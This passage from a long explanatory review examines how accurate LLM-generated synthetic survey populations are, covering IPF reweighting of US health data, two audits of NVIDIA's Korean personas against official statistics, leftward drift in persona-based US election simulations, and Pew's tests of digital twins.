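The direct estimates are noisy because some counties have few respondents, so the lower figures probably understate IPF's accuracy. For cancer in New York, the correlation was about 0.3 with the direct survey estimates but 0.75 with records from the state's cancer registry. IPF did better for high blood pressure, which is closely tied to demographics, than for asthma, where the correlation with Florida's direct estimates was slightly negative. These results used real people's answers, and AI-written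 answers won't make IPF any better at locating asthma.

### What the comparison can't settle

The populations built from real answers had an unfair advantage in the state-level comparison because they consist of copied BRFSS respondents, and the BRFSS was also the benchmark for most of the health variables. Their divergences of 0.000 for depression, exercise and heart disease mainly show that copying and reweighting a survey does not change its totals much, not that the survey was right about Colorado. The real answers have the same advantage at tract level, where the benchmark is PLACES, because it is also built on the BRFSS.

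The language models may also have had an advantage, because the BRFSS is a prominent public survey and Anderson and colleagues think some of its structure was probably in the training data. GPT-4.1 clearly did not recall the insurance figures, but it may still have recalled information about the variables on which it did well, such as the well-publicised differences in health between Mississippi and other states. The researchers recommend testing the models on surveys, places and periods that are less likely to be in their training data.

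The study also compares only single variables and two tract-level rates, leaving joint distributions for future work. Marciaga, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Public Health Responses using Survey-Augmented Large Language Models*, examined how attributes combine in an American survey on flu vaccination. They gave several language models much more help than Anderson and colleagues did, grouping the real respondents by their attitudes to vaccines and using those groups in the prompts. The models generally reproduced the distributions of beliefs, risk perceptions and behaviour, but did less well at reproducing how these varied together within one person. A classifier could still tell the synthetic records from the real ones.

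### The recommended use

Anderson and colleagues recommend AI-written surveys as a supplementary or provisional source, especially where conventional survey data are limited or unavailable, but not as a replacement for a good survey. They consider unguided generation too unreliable for variables that are rare, complex or policy-sensitive. Their results for insurance, which is all three, support that warning.

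The case for provisional use is weaker. Colorado and Mississippi already have excellent health surveys, so they don't need synthetic ones. The places that do need them have probably produced less text for a model to learn from, so a test in two American states is weak evidence of how well the method would work there. A modeller in such a place should at least list the categories that must exist, such as uninsured people, and check that the model has generated some of each before running IPF.

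Even a much better version would be unsuitable for judging whether a local programme had worked. CDC's *Using the Data* gives this warning about PLACES, whose estimates show the level of illness or smoking expected from an area's population. A town's estimate would not reflect even a very successful campaign against smoking. Populations fitted with IPF have the same limitation, and unlike PLACES they normally come without confidence intervals, so an official can't see how uncertain a tract's figure is.

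The study's prompts were deliberately minimal, and better ones might well get GPT-4.1 to generate uninsured respondents. Newer models might include them even with minimal prompts. But *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers can't infer the quality of a synthetic sample from a model's general ability, and must test each combination of model, prompt and use. GPT-4.1's results support this, since its average error before fitting was twice as large in Mississippi as in Colorado, with the same method.

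## Nemotron-Personas-Korea: two audits against official statistics

GPT-4.1 could leave every uninsured person out of its records for Colorado and Mississippi because it generated all the attributes itself. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas datasets rely less on the language model. A statistical model draws each person's age, sex, occupation and other basic attributes, and a language model then writes a description of that person. Nemotron-Personas-Korea, released on 20 April 2026, contains one million invented adults aged 19 to 99. Two independent audits checked it against South Korea's official tables, which are unusually detailed.

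NVIDIA uses the personas mainly as raw material for training its own AI models. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) report in *NeMo Data Designer* that by August 2026 there were ten regional datasets, for regions with about 2.4 billion inhabitants, and 410,000 downloads. Researchers also use the personas as stand-ins for the public. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), language models such as GPT-6 Sol play Korean and American personas in policy debates. For this use, personas of nurses or pensioners, for example, need the same mix of other characteristics as real nurses or pensioners.

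### How NVIDIA builds a person

NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a note for developers from June 2026, describes four stages in creating a persona. First, a program draws scores for five personality traits from a bell curve. Second, a probabilistic graphical model, much like the Bayesian network in the Korean travel study, draws the demographic attributes. It might draw an age, then a level of education for someone of that age, then an occupation. Third, a language model uses these scores and attributes to write about the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies. Fourth, it turns all this into short descriptions of the person in different roles, such as worker, traveller and cook.

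The Korean edition used Gemma 4 31B, an open language model from Google. Population figures came from the national statistics service, KOSIS, and first names from Supreme Court records.

Greco and colleagues report that a language model by itself could not reproduce the American age distribution, let alone the distribution of education by place and sex. They give no figures for this test, but the result fits what other researchers found when they asked language models to sample from known distributions.

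The announcement on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), calls every persona "demographically accurate". NVIDIA is more careful in its documentation, *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale*, which covers an extended Korean edition. It explains there that the model treats sex, income, education and field of study as independent influences on a person's occupation and ignores their combined effects.

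Occupation can still depend on sex under such an assumption. Suppose half of all workers are men and 10% of workers operate machines. Men do so 1.5 times as often as the average worker, women half as often, and engineering graduates twice as often. A model that multiplies these effects gives male engineering graduates a 30% chance (10% × 1.5 × 2) and female ones a 10% chance (10% × 0.5 × 2). It would miss anything peculiar to women with engineering degrees, but men would still operate machines three times as often as women. The assumption therefore need not weaken the link between sex and occupation, or between field of study and occupation, yet both links were too weak in the Korean data.

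### Cramér's V and the association ratio

Joonhyung Bae of the Korean university KAIST published the first audit, *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, in June 2026. It focuses on the combinations that NVIDIA's documentation says the model simplifies, and compares them with official tables.

Bae measures the strength of an association with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two characteristics are independent and 1 when they are as closely linked as possible. For a table of N people,

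V = √(χ² ÷ (N × (k − 1)))

where k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. To get χ², one takes the difference between each cell's count and its count under independence, squares it, divides it by the count under independence, and adds up the results.

In the minibus town, 111 people are over 65 and have no car, compared with the 60 expected if age and car ownership were independent. The town's V is 0.28. A synthetic population with the right totals but only 90 such people has a V of 0.16. The ratio of the synthetic V to the real one is 0.59, because the synthetic count exceeds 60 by 30 and the real count exceeds it by 51. Bae flags any combination with a ratio below 0.7, a rule of thumb with no basis in statistical theory.

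The audit covered six combinations.

| | V, synthetic | V, official | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and being in the labour force | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Sex, birth year and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

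Considered separately, the basic characteristics match the official figures well. The share of women is within 0.06 percentage points, provincial population shares are off by an average of 0.06 points, and the age distribution is very close. Education fits less well, because the share of people with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 points too high.

### Women and men at work

Bae used keyword rules to sort the dataset's 2,120 different job titles into the nine main classes of the Korean occupational classification. The table shows women's share of the workers in six of those classes.

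| | Synthetic | Official |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 39.5% | 18.8% |
| Professionals | 49.0% | 48.3% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 52.8% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 11.1% |
| Machine operators | 29.3% | 9.7% |
| Elementary occupations | 42.7% | 51.4% |

The dataset has two to three times the real share of women in the most male-dominated occupational classes, and too few women in clerical and elementary work. A researcher who used it to study the pay gap, or to study who would lose their jobs if factories automated, would start from a labour market much less segregated by sex than Korea's.

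The ratio of 0.578 depends on the keyword rules, however. Bae checked 757 job titles by hand against the official classification. The automatic methods had put building guards in services, for example, but they belong in elementary occupations, and correcting this moved 28,754 records. The ratio is 0.725 with the checked titles alone and 0.713 when the keyword rules handle the remaining titles, both just above the threshold.

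The higher figures are probably closer to the truth. Mistakes in sorting job titles tend to weaken the measured link between sex and occupation, so they probably explain part of the weak association in the first result. The ratio stayed below 0.7 when Bae randomly scrambled up to 20% of the codes, but this is weak support, because random errors are expected to lower the ratio. The hand check is also imperfect, because Bae could see the automatic suggestions while deciding. Still, even a ratio of 0.725 means that more than a quarter of the association is missing, and the excess of female managers and machine operators is about as large with the checked titles.

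### Graduates and conscripts

The link between field of study and occupation is even weaker. Bae compared the synthetic graduates with a survey of 11,823 people who had recently finished four-year degrees. Among graduates in engineering, manufacturing and construction, 18.1% of the real ones operated plant or machinery, compared with 3.8% of the synthetic ones. The share of synthetic graduates in professional jobs was also too low in every field listed below.

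| Share in professional jobs | Synthetic | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Education graduates | 40.2% | 83.0% |
| Health and welfare graduates | 44.3% | 79.5% |
| Information technology graduates | 25.9% | 65.3% |
| Engineering, manufacturing and construction graduates | 29.7% | 53.1% |

Many of the missing engineers are in offices. The dataset puts 44.3% of engineering graduates in clerical jobs, and the survey 19.1%.

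The survey covers recent graduates and the dataset covers all ages, so Bae repeated the comparison with only the synthetic graduates aged 23 to 26. The gap in plant work stayed at about 14 points. The survey also dates from several years before the dataset and uses different job codes, which Bae had to translate. The translation may have added errors, since 18.1% seems high for university graduates operating machinery, but such errors seem unlikely to account for half the teachers and nurses.

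Military service is the clearest failure. Most Korean men serve as conscripts in their late teens or twenties. Bae estimates from conscription records that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are serving at any one time, depending on whether alternative civilian service counts. In the dataset, 1.1% of men aged 19 to 25 are on active duty. The age bands differ, but even if nobody aged 23 to 25 served, the real rate for men aged 19 to 25 would be around 15%. The dataset's rate is higher, at 1.7%, among men aged 31 to 35.

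NVIDIA notes that soldiers make up about 1% of employed people in the dataset and presents the army's large share of them as realistic. That may be accurate for career soldiers. Korea's labour force statistics leave out the military, which may partly explain the missing conscripts, but Bae could not establish the cause. The dataset records only whether someone is on active duty, so it can't distinguish a reservist from a man who was exempt.

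### The checks that passed

Bae included two combinations that the dataset ought to get right, to check that the method could also produce a pass. One was first names by birth year and sex. Old-fashioned names such as Young-ja and Soon-ja belong to 14% of the people born before 1950 and 0.25% of those born between 1990 and 2007, as one would expect from Korean naming fashions. The other was marital status by sex, where every share was within 2.9 percentage points of the official one.

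NVIDIA probably drew both combinations from the official sources that Bae used to check them, so the passes are little evidence about combinations that NVIDIA did not build in. The marital result is also less reliable than it looks, because elsewhere in the audit Bae reports a 9.3-point shortage of unmarried people and doesn't explain the difference.

Large errors can also occur when the ratio is above 0.7. Labour force participation passed with a ratio of 1.09, yet the rate for men in their twenties is 61% in the synthetic population and 45% in the real one, and the synthetic rates for people over 60 are about 13 percentage points too low. Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so errors in different age groups can offset each other.

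Bae also trained a simple statistical model on the synthetic people to predict occupation from sex, age and education. When tested on other synthetic people, the model predicted a mix of occupations that almost perfectly matched the actual mix. When tested on 816 employed respondents to a real Korean survey, the total variation distance (TVD) between the predicted and actual mixes was 15.9 points.

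### Six other countries

Bae ran a simpler version of the occupation check on the other six countries then in the collection. It divides women's share of each occupational group in the dataset by their share in official figures and counts the groups where the result falls outside 0.8 to 1.25.

| | Groups outside the range | Largest error in women's share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4 of 9 | Machine operators, +19.6 |
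| United States | 5 of 10 | Construction labourers, +46.5 |
| India | 4 of 8 | Service and sales workers, +44.1 |
| Singapore | 4 of 7 | Service and sales workers, −29.3 |
| Japan | 2 of 7 | Agriculture and forestry, +14.6 |
| Brazil | 1 of 6 | Construction trades, +6.2 |
| France | 0 of 6 | Artisans, −5.9 |

Going by the American figure, about half of the synthetic construction labourers are women, compared with about 4% in reality. Among customer service representatives, the synthetic share of women is 26 percentage points too low.

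These results can't be used to rank the datasets, because the job categories and official sources differ. The French edition has only eight job labels, and broad groups hide errors. When Bae merged Korea's nine classes into six, the number outside the range fell from four to two. The Japanese edition records industries instead of occupations. India has four groups outside the range when compared with a recent labour survey, but seven when compared with its 2011 census. Bae presents the results to show that the method works elsewhere and leaves proper audits to local experts.

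### Which official population?

Even the good match on age, sex and province depends on the comparison population. NVIDIA's documentation mentions no simplifying assumption about these three variables. The second audit, Song and Hong's *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026), sorted the million records into 204 cells, one for each combination of sex, six age groups and 17 provinces. It then measured the TVD between the records and several official versions of the Korean adult population.

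| Official source | Who it counts | TVD, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Register, April 2026 | Nationals, including those living abroad | 1.81 |
| Register, January 2025 | The same | 0.75 |
| Register, October 2024 | The same | 0.83 |
| Census, November 2024 | Nationals living in Korea | 0.56 |
| Census, November 2024 | Everyone living in Korea | 1.42 |
| Census, November 2025 | Nationals living in Korea | 1.39 |
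| Census, November 2025 | Everyone living in Korea | 1.49 |

Song and Hong point out that the largest possible error for any group defined by sex, age group and province, 1.81 points, equals the margin of error of a random survey of about 2,900 people. An error of 0.56 points would equal the margin of error of a survey of about 30,000 people.

They also calculated two benchmarks. A population with the right totals for sex, age and province but no association between them would be 5.20 points from the April 2026 register. A million people drawn at random from the register would be about 0.51 points from it. The dataset is clearly off by more than chance in the table's first comparison, but about as close as a random draw in the fourth.

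The dataset stays the same while the population ages and moves. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register shifted by 1.60 points, more than twice the dataset's distance from the January 2025 register. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the dataset, which almost exactly matches their share of the register in January 2025, but by April 2026 that share had risen to 16.3%. The gap in April 2026 is more likely due to out-of-date figures than to a problem with how NVIDIA's method handles old people.

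The definition of who is counted matters about as much as the date. The register counts people at their registered address, even if they are studying or working abroad, and leaves out foreigners. The census counts people where they live and can include foreign residents, of whom 1.9 million were adults in 2024. The 2024 census with foreign residents differs from the 2024 census of nationals by 1.31 points, more than either the dataset or the register does.

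The close match with the 2024 census of nationals suggests that NVIDIA used it or something similar. Song and Hong do not claim this, because they tried many references and the closest of many is bound to look like a good match. The right reference also depends on the purpose. Korean election polls must use the register, while a health ministry planning clinics would want a reference that covers everyone who lives in the country. The dataset is 1.4 to 1.5 points off from that reference.

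### Weighting the finished personas

Users can correct an outdated age structure by weighting the personas. If 15.2% of the personas are 70 or over and the current population share is 16.3%, each persona in that age group counts as about 1.07 people.

Song and Hong tried two weighting methods. Raking, the survey researcher's name for IPF, fits the weights to the totals for sex, age and province. It reduced the TVD between the personas and the April 2026 register from 1.81 to 0.73 points. It also made the choice of month much less important. Across 19 months of register data, the gap between the best and worst fit fell from 1.47 to 0.27 points. Cell weighting weights each persona by its cell's official share divided by the cell's synthetic share, so all 204 cells match exactly by construction. It needs a full official table and at least one persona in every cell, and here the smallest cell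 had 246.

Neither method needed extreme weights. Under cell weighting, the weights ranged from 0.87 to 1.24, and the loss of precision was negligible. With single years of age, however, 25 of the 2,754 cells are empty, so exact cell weighting no longer works. Bae found a similar problem when splitting the dataset by sex, age band, province, education and occupation, which left 89,215 people in groups of fewer than five.

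Weights can only correct the characteristics they are based on. All men in their twenties in Seoul get the same weight, so if 1% of them are soldiers before weighting, 1% are soldiers afterwards. Weighting also leaves the share of women among machine operators within each cell unchanged.

A user could add the official table of occupation by sex to the weighting targets, so that each female machine operator counted as roughly a third of a person. The weighted data would then match the table, but the engineering graduates would still be in the wrong jobs, and the new weights might make some other attribute less accurate, as happened with body mass index in Mississippi. Reweighting cannot fix the shortage of conscripts, because each young soldier in the dataset would have to stand for a dozen or more real ones, and the descriptions may be those of career soldiers.

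### Which model made the errors

Bae lists three possible reasons for the surplus of women in male-dominated jobs: a deliberate choice by NVIDIA, the default settings of its software, or a tendency of Gemma to even out differences. Bae can't tell them apart because the audit used only the finished records.

Gemma probably did not cause these errors. NVIDIA says in its developer note that the language model receives a person's sex, age and occupation in its prompt and adds text to them. If NVIDIA followed this procedure for Korea, the occupations were already assigned, and the conscripts already missing, before Gemma wrote anything. The errors would then come from the statistical model or the figures behind it. Using a conventional statistical model to avoid the weaknesses of language models can still produce such errors, because the model will leave out or weaken associations that its builders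 did not supply.

Any errors Gemma introduced would be in the descriptions, which add hobbies, ambitions and habits that censuses don't record. Neither audit compared these with real people. The name check comes closest, because Bae took the names from the written text, but the prompt includes the name and an instruction to use it, so the check shows only that Gemma copied it correctly.

Having another language model answer questions as one of these people adds further error. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, found that answers given this way by Gemini 3.5 Flash and the Korean model EXAONE missed real survey figures by 14 to 19 points on average. The written descriptions still made the answers more accurate than demographics alone. An age structure that is 1.81 points off can't cause errors that large. Song and Hong note that their figure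 limits the error in survey answers only if the personas in each cell answer as real people in that cell would.

### What the auditors want NVIDIA to publish

NVIDIA names the institutions that supplied its figures and gives dates for some of the sources, such as health check-up records from the end of 2024. For the population figures, its documentation names only KOSIS and omits the tables, their dates and the population they cover. Song and Hong want providers to state all of these and to explain how they divided people among the combinations of sex, age and region. A user could then learn from the documentation that the age structure dates from about the end of 2024, instead of having to test it against 19 months of registers.

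Bae asks providers to say which totals they used and which joint distributions they checked. They should list each simplifying assumption in machine-readable form, with the characteristics involved, the source and whether anyone has compared the result with an official table. Documentation should also say where a field merges important categories, as the military service field does. To determine which model caused the errors, Bae would need the diagram behind the occupation draws, the software settings, a small sample of the generation logs and information about how Google trained Gemma.

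NVIDIA has met part of this request by releasing the software for building such statistical models, with a worked American example. However, the documentation for the extended Korean edition calls the statistical model behind it proprietary. In September 2026, Greco and colleagues acknowledged that drawing attributes from chosen distributions does not guarantee a match with a real population, and advised users who need a match to compare the data with outside statistics. Cost is not much of an obstacle, since Bae's audit used public tables and about $14 of paid AI services.

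## US elections: what happens when a model adds more traits

The errors in the Korean personas probably arose before Gemma wrote anything, in the statistical model that assigned jobs and military service. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, studied the reverse case. It took age, sex, race and state from census data that show how these characteristics combine, and used language models to generate everything else. The more a model added, the further left the simulated presidential vote moved. In one simulation of the 2024 election, every state voted Democratic, although Donald Trump actually carried 31 of the 50.

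### Four levels of persona

| Level | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race, state | Drawn from census joint distributions |
| Objective | The above plus income, education, occupation, industry and similar facts | Language model, using the census's categories |
| Subjective | The above plus personality scores, habits, lifestyle, religion, ideology and political views | Language model, mostly in its own words |
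| Descriptive | A free description of the person, based on the meta persona | Language model |

One example in the paper starts with a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas. At the objective level she becomes a financial analyst who speaks Spanish at home. At the subjective level she is a political independent who corrects people's grammar. In the free description she is Elena Moreno, who has a strong connection to her heritage and excelled in her education.

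Li and colleagues drew 1,000 meta personas for each state. Six open models wrote the fuller versions: Athene-70B, Llama 3.1 70B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Mixtral-8x7B, Nemotron-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The published collection contains about a million personas.

To simulate an election, the researchers gave a language model one persona at a time, told it to stay objective, and had it choose a candidate on that person's behalf. They then counted the choices in each state.

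### The drift to the left

Li and colleagues began with 2024 because most of the models' training data predated that election. When Llama 3.1 70B was used both to write the personas and to simulate their votes, the meta personas came closest to the real result. The vote moved further left as the model-written content increased, and the descriptive personas produced the Democratic sweep. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 also shifted left, although the models' training data presumably included those results.

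The researchers also had each model vote as the personas the other models had written. Without this check, a bias in one model's voting could be mistaken for a bias in its personas. The drift appeared across these combinations, so it was not specific to Llama.

The paper scores each simulation by its alignment, which is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real votes. With two candidates, that distance is the error in one candidate's share, so a score of 0.9 means an error of 10 percentage points. The scores are charted on a scale from 0.5 to 0.9.

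If every persona in a state votes Democratic, the score equals the real Democratic share, so a unanimous simulation of a closely divided state scores about 0.5. Tossing a coin for each voter would split every state about evenly. In 2024 that would have averaged about 0.9, because most states were within roughly 10 points of an even split, so a simulation with a lower average is less accurate than coin tosses.

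Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in June 2024, before the election. They had it vote as personas from the same collection in nine states. With the meta personas, the simulated vote matched the actual winner in eight states, all but Nevada. With the objective personas, it matched in five, and the Democratic share was higher in all nine.

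The objective personas contain no political views, religion or personality, so the drift starts before the model writes anything openly political. But Llama 3.1 70B wrote these personas, so the test doesn't show whether a newer model would write more representative ones.

### Cars, films and cheerful people

Li and colleagues also asked the personas 20 questions about climate, education, technology, shopping and entertainment. As the model-written content increased, the personas more often chose a $35,000 low-emission car over a $25,000 car that polluted more. They also came to prefer the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The researchers had no real answers to these questions, so the results show that the personas' answers drifted but not which personas were closest to the public. Even so, a car company's estimate of demand for the greener car would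 depend on how much biography it had requested.

A comparison with real people used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions and answers from the Pew Research Center. The questions covered 15 topics, including guns, race, privacy and driverless vehicles. The main chart of these results ranks the topics by how much the alignment score varied between the four kinds of persona. This variance measures how sensitive the answers were to the added content, but not whether the extra detail helped or hurt. The chart is therefore weaker evidence of a leftward drift than the election results are.

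The wording of the personas may explain this. Li and colleagues ran them through TextBlob, a program that scores how positive and how subjective a text is. Both scores rose as the models wrote more, and the descriptive personas were clearly the most positive. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were common in them, while hardship and bad experiences were largely missing.

Some of this increase is bound to happen when a table of occupations and incomes becomes a story, because a table contains few emotional words. The absence of hardship is more significant, because a real electorate includes people who are lonely, angry or in debt. The researchers suggest that the cheerful tone skewed the answers, but they did not test this by rewriting the same personas in a neutral tone.

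### How correct demographics can give a wrong vote

The fuller personas had the same ages, sexes, races and states as the meta personas, so they still matched the census on these characteristics. The vote could go wrong anyway because the added traits did not come from the conditional distribution, meaning the shares of each trait among real people with a given age, sex, race and state. For a demographic group d and an added trait t, the group's vote is

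P(vote | d) = Σ P(vote | t, d) × P(t | d)

where the sum runs over all the values of the trait. A language model that invents the trait replaces P(t | d) with its own shares. Nothing in the census targets constrains those shares.

Suppose 30% of the middle-aged white women in some state have a degree, and 60% of the graduates and 42% of the non-graduates vote Democratic. The group's Democratic share is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 42%, or 47.4%. Now suppose a language model gives 70% of these women a degree, perhaps because the lives it describes tend to be successful. The share becomes 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 42%, or 54.6%, which turns a Democratic minority into a majority. This happens even though every woman has the right age, sex, race and state, each is believable on her own, and the voting rates for graduates and non-graduates are right.

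Each trait the model adds can introduce another error. At the subjective level, the model writes each person's political views, and if it makes too many people Democrats, that error carries over almost directly into the vote.

The voting model may also make wrong predictions from accurate details. If it associates volunteering with Democrats, the simulated vote would shift left even if the number of volunteers were correct. Comparing the generated incomes, education and occupations with census microdata would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues' analysis of the profiles concentrates on tone.

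### One answer per persona

A small lean can also turn into a landslide when the voting model gives a single answer for each persona. If it always gives the more likely answer, all the graduates in the example vote Democratic and everyone else votes Republican. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the cheerful wording raises the Democratic share among non-graduates from 42% to 51%.

| | Democratic share, votes in proportion | Democratic share, most likely answer only |
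|---|---|---|
| Real traits | 47.4% | 30% |
| Too many graduates | 54.6% | 70% |
| Too many graduates, cheerful wording | 57.3% | 100% |

The invented details move the underlying vote by 10 points, but counting only the most likely answers turns this into a swing of 70.

The real prompt was close to this. It told the model to choose one option and, if several fitted, to pick one at random according to their probabilities. Zhao, Du and Wang found that language models are bad at such random draws, so that instruction probably did little. Li and colleagues then counted the chosen answers, not the probabilities behind them. They tried several versions of the prompt, which made no substantial difference, but those versions were meant to encourage neutrality.

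Li and Yao's results show near-unanimity even without invented traits. With the meta personas, GPT-4.1 gave Kamala Harris 98.2% of the vote in California and Trump none, while the real shares were 58.7% and 38.5%. All of its simulated Black voters chose Harris, compared with 83% of real ones. California counts as one of the eight correct states, although its alignment score would be only about 0.6.

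Such certainty is unjustified because traits like these predict votes rather poorly. Li and Yao also tried to predict the votes of 2,882 real respondents to the American National Election Studies from their sex, race, education, income and a few other characteristics. A simple regression was right for 64.8% of them and GPT-4.1 for 61.0%, compared with 53% for guessing Harris every time.

Other studies have found the same loss of disagreement. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) counted the demographic subgroups in which more than 95% of people gave the same answer on abortion. These made up 40% of subgroups in the real survey but 80% in samples generated with GPT-4 and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that the spread of opinion among simulated respondents, measured by the standard deviation, was on average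 about a quarter of the real spread. On eight questions, every simulated person gave the same answer.

The single-answer prompt cannot have caused the drift, however, because Li and colleagues used the same procedure at all four levels. The difference between levels must come from the personas, but the prompt could have made it much larger, especially in strongly Republican states. Harris won only about 26% of the vote in Wyoming, so a Democratic majority there requires a shift of at least 24 points. Forced answers could produce that majority from a much smaller change in the underlying probabilities. The model could also have produced it by labelling most of its Wyoming personas as Democrats. The published results don't show how much each contributed.

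Asking for each persona's probabilities and averaging them would help settle this. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) uses that design for a multiparty election outside the United States. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), direct answers pushed moderately popular options towards zero and exaggerated prominent ones. Asking for probabilities gave flatter results but slightly inflated rare options.

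Using probabilities has problems too. A researcher can ask the model to state them as percentages or read them from its internal scores for each possible answer. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the two methods can disagree even about which answer is most likely. Averaging the probabilities also leaves the invented traits unchanged, so in the example it would give 57.3%, which is still nearly 10 points too high.

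### More detail, better personalities?

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (October 2025), Bai, Huang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had DeepSeek V3 fill in a 120-item personality questionnaire for 600 personas in each of four conditions. They then plotted the average score on each "Big Five" personality trait by age and measured the distance from the curves for real people, so lower figures are better.

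| Personas | All five traits | Neuroticism | Extraversion | Openness | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model from census data | 70.3 | 32.2 | 21.1 | 28.7 | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| The same, with a prompt to answer honestly | 63.5 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 30.5 |
| Written by the model as if for a novel | 51.2 | 10.0 | 30.8 | 11.9 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
| Fictional characters by human authors | 23.8 | 4.9 | 13.8 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 7.3 |

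Bai and colleagues call this a scaling law, in which more detailed and realistic profiles produce more realistic personalities. The table gives limited support for that claim. The honesty prompt changed the questionnaire instructions, not the profiles, so the first improvement did not come from added detail. The largest improvement came from replacing model-written people with human-written ones, but literary characters are not a sample of any population. The model wrote fuller profiles only in the novel-style condition, where extraversion moved further from the human curve, although the paper's text describes it as corrected.

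The comparison also includes no census-only personas. DeepSeek had added details to even the simplest ones, so the comparison doesn't test the step at which Li and Yao saw the drift begin.

Bai and colleagues did use very short profiles in another experiment, giving five personas the questionnaire 300 times each. Fuller profiles made the scores more consistent across attempts and the five personas easier to tell apart. Consistency is useful in a fictional character, but a persona who votes Democratic on all 300 attempts may still be a poor choice to represent Wyoming voters.

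The two studies also measured different outcomes and used different reference data. Li and colleagues compared votes with state results and opinions with Pew's survey answers. Bai and colleagues compared the average personality at each age with real averages. A population could do well on that test even if all its 40-year-olds had the same average personality. It could also do well with any mix of political views, because the questionnaire doesn't measure voting.

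The two studies mostly don't conflict, and they partly agree. The simplest personas in the personality study were too agreeable, too conscientious and not neurotic enough, which resembles the cheerfulness Li and colleagues found. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues warn of a "double bias", in which the model's preferences affect both the profiles it writes and the answers it gives as those people. They expect rich detail from real people to limit this bias, but synthetic profiles to amplify it.

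Only the result for the novel-style personas fits poorly with this pattern, because more model-written detail improved it overall. The prompt called for characters with fears, goals, memories and relationships, which may have countered the usual optimism. If so, the kind of detail matters as well as the amount, and a better prompt might reduce the drift in elections, but neither study had the novel-style personas vote.

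Other evidence is against adding detail for its own sake. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, predicted customer behaviour with personas of different lengths. Predictions from personas with only an age and a gender were right 61.8% of the time. Detailed customer profiles did worse, at 52.7% when a model wrote them and 50.7% when experts defined them.

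A persona's relevance and accuracy probably matter more than its length. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, cut performance on some tasks by up to 30 percentage points. In other studies it cites, answers from real surveys and interviews improved predictions. Methods that take traits from such data avoid the replacement of P(t | d) described above, provided the people who supplied the data represent the population.

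## Inferred opinions compared with the answers of real respondents

A persona built from a real person's record avoids the invented biographies that moved the election simulations to the left. Its answers can still be wrong, because a language model has to infer the person's opinions from the recorded traits. In September 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested how well models do this. Its synthetic respondents were digital twins, which *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) defines as language models that use detailed information about a particular person to mimic that person's behaviour.

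Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins reproduced the results of high-quality polls poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

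Pew Research Center believes that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public, so it isn't a neutral judge of a method that would replace its interviews. But its findings fit those of earlier studies. In a Q&A about polling, Pew says those studies show that AI estimates stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement.

### How a correct average can hide both errors

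Exaggerated group differences and near-unanimous answers are closely related, and neither has to affect the overall result. Suppose a country is half Democrats and half Republicans, and a pollster asks whether they support a new tax.

| | Real people | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats in favour | 65% | 95% |
| Republicans in favour | 35% | 5% |
| Everyone in favour | 50% | 50% |

The twins match the national figure exactly but triple the gap between the parties, from 30 points to 90. They also remove most of the disagreement within each party.

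The variance, a measure of how much answers differ, shows why the two errors occur together. For a yes-or-no question with a share p in favour, the variance is p × (1 − p). It splits into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between the groups' averages

Among the real people, the variance within parties is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. Each party is 15 points from the national average, so the variance between parties is 0.15², or 0.0225. The total is 0.25. Among the twins, the variance is 0.0475 within parties and 0.2025 between them, which also adds up to 0.25. Party accounts for 9% of the variance in the real country and 81% in the synthetic one. As long as the national share is correct, the total can't change, so exaggerating the gap between the parties reduces the disagreement within them.

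On a question with more than two answers, the spread of answers across the whole population can shrink too, even when the average is correct. If real people spread evenly over a scale from 1 to 5 and every twin answers 3, both averages are 3. A ministry counting the people who strongly object would get zero instead of 20%.

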